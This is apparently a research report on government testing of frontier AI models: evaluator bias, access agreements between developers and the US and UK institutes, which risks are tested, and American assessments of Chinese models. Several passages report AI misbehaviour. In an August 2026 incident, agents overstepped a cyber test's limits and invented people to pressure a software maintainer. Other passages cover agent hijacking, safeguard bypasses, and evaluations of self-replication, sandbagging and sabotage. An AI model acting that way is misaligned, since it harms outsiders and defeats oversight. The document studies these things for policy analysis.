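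Patent offices are a closer comparison to AI testing, since they judge new technology and their decisions affect national industries. International treaties require them to treat foreign and domestic inventors alike. *Patent examination outcomes and the national treatment principle* (Webster, Jensen and Palangkaraya, 2014) studied 47,947 matched applications at the European and Japanese offices and found that domestic inventors were more likely to obtain a patent. Their advantage was greater in technologies where the domestic economy specialised. *Are Foreigners Treated Equally under the Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (de Rassenfosse, Jensen and Julius, 2019) reported a systematic bias against foreign firms at the five largest patent offices.

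This finding looked settled until Petit, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and Gimeno-Fabra (2021), in *Global patent systems*, questioned the measure. An application can fail because the examiner rejects it or because the applicant gives up, and companies may have less reason to persist in a foreign market. The three researchers examined how the European, Japanese and American offices had handled 2,400 inventions submitted to all three at the same time, and found no national bias at any stage. Their sample is much smaller, and inventions worth patenting on three continents may not be typical. But the disagreement shows how outcomes can differ without any difference in treatment. If American models pass more tests than foreign ones, that alone will not prove that an American tester favoured them.

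### Who hires the evaluator

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may pollute heavily have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there, run with the state regulator and covering 473 plants. About half the plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

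Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The regulator introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from pay, assignment or checking. It is still the strongest study of its kind, because the researchers controlled who worked under which system and could measure what the plants actually emitted.

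Evaluators may not need a financial reason to take sides. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous several offenders were. Everyone received the same case files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The effect was smaller on a scoring system that relied more on facts such as the offender's age and criminal record.

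This is probably the closest parallel to leadership framing, since the only thing that changed was whose side the experts thought they were on. But courts expect each side to have its own expert, and the experts may have adapted to that role. The study also had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether one side exaggerated the danger, the other understated it, or both.

Evaluators can also be harsher on their own side. *Judges, Juveniles, and In-Group Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan, 2017) examined juvenile courts in one US state that assigned cases to judges at random. Black judges were more likely than white judges to lock up Black defendants, and white judges were similarly harder on white defendants. Perhaps people sometimes hold their own group to a higher standard, or feel that its offenders let the rest of the group down. An AI tester who takes pride in the national industry could be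 harsher on a careless domestic company for the same reasons. Such results are less common than findings of favouritism, although this may partly reflect what researchers look for and what journals publish.

### How far the findings apply to AI testing

Bias in these studies tended to be greatest where evaluators had the most freedom to use their judgement. In an AI evaluation, a tester's loyalties can do little to change a score that software calculates, but testers have far more freedom in setting up the test and describing the result. Any home bias would therefore probably appear in how much effort they put into the test and how they word their findings, and a reader who sees only the scores could easily miss it.

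The banking studies also found that state supervisors were most lenient when their local economy was struggling. By analogy, testers might be most reluctant to report bad news when the country's lead in AI looks small, such as just after a rival has released a strong model. The analogy is limited because a poor rating can raise a bank's insurance costs and block a merger, whereas an institute that tests models by voluntary agreement usually cannot stop a release. Its staff may feel freer to report a danger because their report has fewer consequences.

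Most of the evaluators in these studies gave a grade, a verdict or a mark on a scale that stayed the same for years. Safety institutes more often report scores and leave others to set the threshold for concern. This removes one place where bias could enter, but it also makes bias harder to measure. Without a set threshold, a researcher cannot count how often domestic and foreign models fail, and because tests change as models improve, last year's scores may not be comparable with this year's.

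There are also few frontier models and few people who know how to test them. Agarwal and colleagues had more than 45,000 examinations. If AI testers had a bias of the same relative size, a third of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 140 independent assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. An institute that assesses a few dozen models a year would take years to do that many, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed. A bias large enough to matter could therefore go unnoticed even if every result were public.

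The shortage of specialists also limits how far governments can copy remedies that worked elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors at random because many auditors could measure smoke from a chimney. An AI institute may have only one or two people who understand a risk such as a model helping someone modify a virus, and they may have trained or worked with the people who built the model. Outsiders with no ties to the industry could treat developers more equally but know less about them, as happened with bank supervision at the ECB.

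The biggest difference is that AI testers rarely learn whether they were right. A bank's collapse, a borrower's default, or a second measurement of a factory's emissions can show that an earlier evaluation was wrong. But a model may be able to help build a weapon without anyone ever trying to use it that way, so years without a disaster do not show that the test was sound. If a disaster happens, investigators may struggle to establish how much the model contributed. Retesting can reveal that an evaluator missed a capability, but not how much harm the capability would have done. Without some outside measure of the truth, people can disagree indefinitely about whether a tester is lenient or realistic.

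Researchers could test for this bias directly by giving AI evaluators identical test records and telling half of them that a domestic company made the model, and the other half that a rival country's company did. They could also vary whether the instructions mentioned national leadership, which none of the studies above did. Ordinary comparisons cannot isolate these effects because testers know where each model comes from, as CAISI's staff did when they assessed Chinese models. About 22 evaluators in each group would probably be enough to detect a bias as large as the largest that Murrie and colleagues found. Detecting a bias like that of the state bank supervisors would take about 140 in each group, so several institutes would have to take part.

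## How governments obtain access to the models they test

Most government access to unreleased models is voluntary, so a government and a developer usually set the terms in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that neither can enforce in court. Because testers can judge only what the developer lets them examine, those terms limit which dangers they can find, however honest they are.

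### How the terms of access limit a test

An agreement has to specify which version of the model testers receive, whether its safeguards are on, how long they can use it, what they must keep confidential and who may publish the findings. Public announcements usually omit these details. OpenAI disclosed some of its terms when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The outside testers of OpenAI's o3 model included the US and British institutes and several private groups. The longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks, and OpenAI capped the number of queries they could send. Some received a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

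Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capabilities, because a model with safeguards may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen even if it could. They also need the finished safeguards to find out whether an attacker could get around them, but the developer may still be working on those when testing begins.

Time and the number of attempts also affect what testers find. When the US institute gave OpenAI's o1 model 40 hacking challenges in 2024, the model solved 35% of them on an average attempt, but 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Similarly, if testers had a hypothetical 2% chance of finding a particular weakness on every working day, they would have an 18% chance of finding it within 10 days and a 64% chance within 50. Real testers get better as they learn the system, so the first two weeks may reveal even less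 than this example suggests.

Confidentiality limits what people other than the testers can learn from a test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results were confidential or needed its approval before publication, although testers could publish freely about independent work on the released model. It also had "the final say" over the contents of its system card, the report that a developer issues on a model's risks and tests. These answers covered outside testers in general, and governments may have negotiated better terms. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks of access and no cap on queries, but declined to name its testers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

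### The 2024 agreements and joint tests

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the institute would get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The stated purpose was to research how to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement did not say how long access would last or who could publish the results. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

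The first model the US and British institutes tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that October. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. In most categories of biology questions, the model did much worse than human experts. But when the American testers gave it specialist software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, which the testers would have missed if they had tried only the model by itself.

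US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their time testing Claude only as "a limited period of access". They expected users to discover better ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the results may understate what the model could do. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings. The institutes warned readers not to treat any of the report's results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

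The joint test of o1 followed in December 2024 and did not cover safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version that often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers. The testers worked around these faults but thought a better version might score higher on many tests. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. The institutes made no claims about the performance of any other version, and strictly speaking that includes the public release.

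The two official accounts of the o1 test also differ on one result. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 36% of the British institute's "apprentice" hacking tasks, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. The technical report gives 46% for both models. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' evaluations in its o1 system card but did not include their results.

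These reports are rigorous in one respect, since the institutes explained their methods and were frank about uncertainty. Their search for dangers was weaker, because the testers had little time and the o1 model they tested was faulty. Both institutes gave the companies their initial findings before the models' release but published the reports only afterwards.

### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

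After the Commerce Department gave the American body its new name and mandate in 2025, it also changed the testing agreements. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said officials had "renegotiated" earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements, so outsiders cannot check how they differ from the earlier ones.

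The stated purpose of the 2024 agreements was to study and reduce safety risks. The 2026 agreements added the aim of giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition", a phrase from Lutnick's June 2025 statement. Leadership framing had therefore moved from the testers' mandate into the terms on which companies hand over their models.

This does not seem to have reduced the depth of testers' access. NIST said that developers "frequently" provided models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreement with xAI may be the clearest gain, because a year earlier the company had reported no outside testing before release. An appeal to national security may have persuaded xAI, but neither side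 has given its reasons. Classified testing could let CAISI examine dangers that it could not study openly, though the public would probably learn less about the results.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described a partnership in which the company would hand over models and also work with NIST to develop methods, datasets and procedures for testing how AI systems fail or withstand misuse. Microsoft's knowledge of its systems could improve the tests, but the company would also be helping to design the kind of test its own models must face.

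Within a week of the announcement, the Commerce Department removed it from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, confirmed on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found that the CAISI site did not contain the deleted details. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, and Rozen found no clear reason for the removal. The text survives in NIST's version. Removing the page did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said CAISI was still testing frontier models in the summer.

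### Britain's memoranda

Britain has published several agreements that combine security research with economic cooperation. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Ministers later signed similar memoranda with the Canadian developer Cohere, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI voice company ElevenLabs.

| Company and date | Economic cooperation | Wording on UK AISI |
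|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Online public services, support for start-ups | "will continue their research collaboration" |
| Cohere, June 2025 | Models and expert help for researchers on government fellowships | "may include exploring research collaborations" |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | AI in government and business, possible work on infrastructure | "may include expanding the existing partnership" |
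| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Scientific AI tools, a version of Gemini for English schools | "priority technical access to its frontier models" |
| ElevenLabs, June 2026 | Public services, skills, creative industries | Builds on an "existing research partnership" |

As director of UK AISI, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the government's memoranda with developers "all include commitments to work with AISI". This overstates the memoranda with Cohere and OpenAI, which state only what the work "may include". Of the first four memoranda, only Google DeepMind's promises access to frontier models, yet UK AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in depth. The memoranda are therefore a poor guide to the access testers get. Those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also state that they are not legally binding.

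Combining the two subjects gives a minister who hopes that OpenAI will help build British data centres a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a related worry, that officials who come to depend on a company's tools may favour it in policy decisions. The Google DeepMind memorandum partly addresses this by stating that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for government contracts. None of the three memoranda has a similar clause to protect the institute's findings from the economic side of the relationship.

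UK AISI has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute promised shared data and joint publications. This work could teach testers how the models behave, but it also makes them co-authors with people whose products they assess.

Other governments have signed agreements with Anthropic. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) described exchanging information about evaluation methods. A memorandum published by the Australian Government (2026) linked cooperation with the company to a national plan for benefiting from AI and "keeping Australians safe".

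### The safety pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pact called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies also promised to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

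The plans for monitoring the pact were vague. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would watch over it. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce the commitments. In early December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies would hire auditors by 31 December, with January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews.

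If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the arrangement will resemble the usual system in Gujarat, where auditors hired by factories failed to report most breaches of a pollution limit. The pact would be more convincing if someone else assigned the auditors or repeated some of their checks. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but on the day Trump signed the pact, he promised not to restrict AI, saying, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

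### Whether dependence on goodwill softens findings

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to keep developers happy. A company that dislikes a report could give testers less time with its next model, withhold the version without safeguards or refuse to take part. Testers might therefore avoid unwelcome findings or word them gently, even if nobody asks them to.

The 2024 report on Claude is an early test of this argument. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by an advocacy group, concluded that the report revealed "significant shortcomings" in how the model handled biology and in its safeguards. Anthropic continued to provide access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes versions of its models with and without protection, details of known weaknesses,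 and direct access to the scores from the software that screens for harmful requests. This is only one company, and another might have restricted access after such criticism.

The institutes used that access to find serious problems, including several ways to get harmful material past Anthropic's screening software. One of these led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits UK AISI with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI worked from May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and screening software in response, and the testers judged the safeguards much stronger by the end.

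CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that July, a month after Lutnick gave it the task of protecting American technology from foreign rules. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. The combination could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is direct evidence that the new mandate did not stop CAISI from looking hard for faults in a leading American product.

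According to Transformer, by July 2026 the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Both institutes relied on voluntary access, so that alone cannot explain the difference. UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It was also testing mostly American products, so national loyalty gave it less reason to be lenient. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody could publish because the work was classified. The system cards do not show which explanation is right.

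Companies also have reasons to want demanding testers. Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that developers do not, and a company worried about criminals gains little from a tester who finds nothing. Companies that expect the government to restrict or delay their models may also now feel less free to refuse its testers access. According to Transformer, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

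However, most of this evidence comes from the developers, who chose what to disclose and usually did so after fixing the problem. Disclosing a fixed problem can even be good publicity. Developers would be much less happy with a finding that a model is too dangerous to release and cannot be fixed quickly. None of the published examples is of that kind, and the 2024 reports expressly avoided judging whether a model was fit for release. The institutes may have avoided that question because the science was too immature or because they had no authority to answer it, but answering it would also put the most goodwill at risk.

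Dependence on a company's goodwill probably does little to stop testers from reporting flaws the company can fix. Whether it discourages them from reporting findings that could delay a release has not been tested. Researchers could compare the access an institute received before and after a critical report. They would need to know how long testers had each model and which version they used, so a description such as "a limited period of access" would not be enough.

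## Which risks are tested and which are left out

Testers usually find only the kinds of danger they look for, even with full access and plenty of time. Ministers and agency heads have a large say in which dangers to test for, and both the British and American governments changed their lists in 2025.

### How a list of risks becomes a set of tests

A risk on a government's list is usually too vague to test. Testers have to decide how the harm would happen, break it into steps and write tasks that a model can pass or fail. UK AISI did this for the risk that a model might copy itself across the internet and escape human control. A model would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make it work) and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep running there. The institute wrote 20 evaluations of these steps, with tasks such as passing a financial company's identity checks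 and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The tasks are simpler than their real-world equivalents, so these scores do not mean that a model could spread across the internet. But without the tests, a minister reading about other risks could easily take the lack of results on this one as good news.

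Testing a risk can also give false comfort if the result goes out of date. In 2025 a study by Active Site found that language models did not make novices better at laboratory work. A popular explanation was that laboratory skill comes from practice, which a chatbot cannot supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. The original finding therefore partly reflected the weaknesses of mid-2025 models, and a government that relied on it a year later might have underestimated the danger. NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for studies of this kind until 22 February 2027.

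### What changed in 2025

The US institute started with a broad remit. Its work covered risks "to national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American technical standards.

The first change came in March 2025, three months before the institute was renamed. WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's research partners. According to the report, reprinted in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. Partners were now to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic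 competitiveness". Smith (2025) pointed out that the previous agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. The instructions applied to outside members of a research consortium, so they did not by themselves change how the institute's own staff tested frontier models.

In June the Department of Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" and hidden malicious behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" allow for other risks, but "demonstrable" is more restrictive, because testing is one of the main ways to demonstrate a risk. If testers can't look for a risk until it has been demonstrated, they may not learn of a new danger until it causes an accident.

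Britain had already changed its list of risks in February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

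In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, UK AISI was already reporting tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of safeguards. But critics worried about its direction. *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, names among the critics Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, saw UK AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

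Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports work on reducing discrimination. Kyle did not say that any of these programmes would test frontier models before release, and the institute is unusual in having the access to do so. Kyle did keep one broader danger on the list, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

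### What the two institutes tested

The table compares work that the two institutes published in 2025 and 2026, and it draws mainly on lists kept by NIST and UK AISI. The American entry on chemistry includes DualChem, a set of test questions that Scale AI published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem's purpose as helping government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

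| Risk | CAISI (later CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hijacking of agents; a Chinese model's hacking ability, jointly with UK AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks with many steps |
| Biology and chemistry | DualChem, through Scale AI; draft guidance on uplift studies | Expert-level questions, laboratory plans, DNA design, help with failed experiments |
| Loss of human control | Guidance on preventing and handling incidents | Self-replication, deliberate underperformance, sabotage of safety research |
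| Effects on users | None listed | Persuasion, emotional dependence, flattery |
| Bias | None listed | None listed |
| Political censorship | Whether Chinese models repeat Chinese government narratives | None listed |

"None listed" means only that the institute's list mentions no published work on the subject. The institute may still have worked on it, since CAISI also does classified work and the lists give many publications only a one-line description.

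The British institute has also studied risks outside national security since it changed its name. It surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. It also ran experiments to measure how much conversations with models shifted people's political views. Larger models were more persuasive, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even greater effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

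In another, more reassuring UK AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves. But UK AISI left more diffuse economic and environmental effects out of the Trends Report, explaining that it studied effects on society that were "closely coupled with capability progress".

CAISI has published nothing comparable about effects on users. It has far less money and fewer staff than UK AISI, which may explain some of the difference. But bias is missing from both lists, so readers can't learn from either institute's published work whether a new frontier model treats people of different races or sexes unfairly.

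### The August 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks, over 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, staff had allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking.

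Agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

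Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. UK AISI is unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The same doubt applies to four incidents that Anthropic found in its records of cyber tests, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

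It is hard to believe that the British incident was a stunt to show off the developers' products, as some commentators suspected of such incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute, not the developers, published the account, and it admitted that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved.

The test was meant to measure what a criminal could do with these models, but it also revealed what the models might do without being asked. This makes it difficult to separate "security" from loss of control, even for a government that wants to test only the first. It also shows that a risk can seem absent because nobody has tested for it. The institute's security staff found the problem through general monitoring of its network, not through the test. The institute then searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews'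 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Before that search, the lack of known earlier cases was weak evidence that there had been none.

UK AISI then designed a test based on the accident. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack without permission more often than the company's earlier models had.

American guidance followed in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The NSA is the government's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. This excludes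 hijacked agents, because they have instructions from an attacker. Recommended precautions include restricting internet access, preventing agents from communicating through unintended channels and stating the limits of the task clearly, all of which address weaknesses in the British test.

The American list had started to widen before the British incident. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It cites the AI Action Plan, which was built around winning a race, as the reason for the work.

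### Why the lists narrowed

Critics of the American changes often blame competition for AI leadership. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The official wording gives this some support. The March instructions mentioned economic competitiveness, and in Britain, *AI Security Institute* (2025), from Kyle's department, DSIT, called on democratic countries to "maintain our leadership in AI".

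Leadership framing best explains why American officials look for foreign influence in AI models. Officials who see AI as a contest between states have more reason to look for propaganda in a rival's models than for political influence in their own country's, though a person reading the same slanted answer might not care where the model came from.

Ordinary party politics better explains why bias and fairness were dropped from the American list. The March instructions echoed the wording of a January 2025 executive order, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. In July, Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from contracts with companies whose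 chatbots showed partisan bias, and the order counted diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the White House also planned to cut references to diversity and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety. The administration still cared whether models were biased, but it objected to different biases. A Republican administration could have wanted all of these changes without any rivalry with China.

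A Labour government made the change in Britain, so American party politics cannot directly explain it. Ministers may have wanted to align with the American administration, since Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's comments on the new name struck a "very similar note" to its position. The only evidence for this motive is that the two governments used similar language at about the same time.

A third explanation is that governments chose the dangers that are most severe and easiest to measure. This fits cyber and biological risks well, since both institutes tested them before and after the 2025 changes and under governments of different parties. A successful attack could do enormous damage, and some of the tests are easy to mark because software can check whether a model found a hidden piece of data. Bias is harder to measure because people disagree about what a fair answer would be.

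But ease of measurement explains less about which risks are tested than it first appears to. UK AISI measured persuasion by randomly assigning people to different conversations, so at least some effects on users can be studied as carefully as hacking. Biological uplift is much harder to measure than hacking, yet it stayed on both lists. Even for tests that software can mark, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Testing a model for political censorship requires much the same judgement as testing it for bias, since someone has to decide what a balanced answer looks like. CAISI published a test for censorship but not one for bias, so difficulty doesn't explain that choice.

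The range of risks tested probably narrowed for several reasons. The severity of weapons and hacking risks is enough to explain why they stayed on the lists, and party politics explains most of what the American government removed. The clearest effect of leadership framing is that CAISI's remit treats political influence as a foreign problem. CAISI could weaken the suspicion of national bias by asking American models the same kinds of political questions it asks foreign ones and publishing the answers.

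### Whether a shorter list makes better tests

A shorter list may let testers examine each risk more thoroughly, but if all the risks matter equally, a longer list is better, because the first few days on a new risk are worth more than extra days on an old one. Suppose again that testers have a 2% chance of finding a weakness on each working day. An institute that divides 200 days equally among 20 risks spends 10 days on each and can expect to find a weakness in about 3.7 of them. If it tests only four, it spends 50 days on each and can expect to find a weakness in about 2.5.

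The answer changes if tests take time to build. Suppose the first eight days on each risk go into preparation. The institute with 20 risks has two days left to test each one and can expect to find weaknesses in about 0.8 of them, while the institute with four can still expect to find weaknesses in about 2.3. These numbers are invented, but preparation does take a lot of work. For biology and chemistry, UK AISI wrote more than 280 questions in each subject, had people with doctorates answer them for comparison, and usually ran each task ten times per model. A small institute could not do that for every possible harm.

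A narrow focus on security risks may also protect an institute's independence. If it had to rule on whether a chatbot's answers about race or religion were fair, each party would have a reason to attack it or replace its staff. Politicians mostly agree that AI shouldn't help people make nerve gas, so testing for that risk is more likely to survive an election. But the government of the day would then be choosing which harms are too controversial to measure.

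UK AISI's work on safeguards shows that concentrated effort can strengthen protection against some harms while leaving others exposed. For some types of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had for a model released six months earlier. In a separate comparison, experts needed about five hours to find a reliable way to make a model answer forbidden biological questions, but only about 10 minutes for other forbidden requests to the same model. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. Government testing has probably encouraged developers to work on biology safeguards, although they also had their own reasons to do so. Safeguards against harms that no government tests for are more likely to be the kind that experts can get past in about 10 minutes.

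## How American testers have assessed Chinese models

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six reports on Chinese AI models. They show how a tester with a duty to promote American AI has treated that industry's main rivals. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of GLM). All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so CAISI could test most of them without asking the developer.

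### The six reports

| Published | Chinese model | What CAISI tested | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release, still behind leading American ones |
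| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | Hacking | Well behind the leading American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Best open-weight model at hacking |

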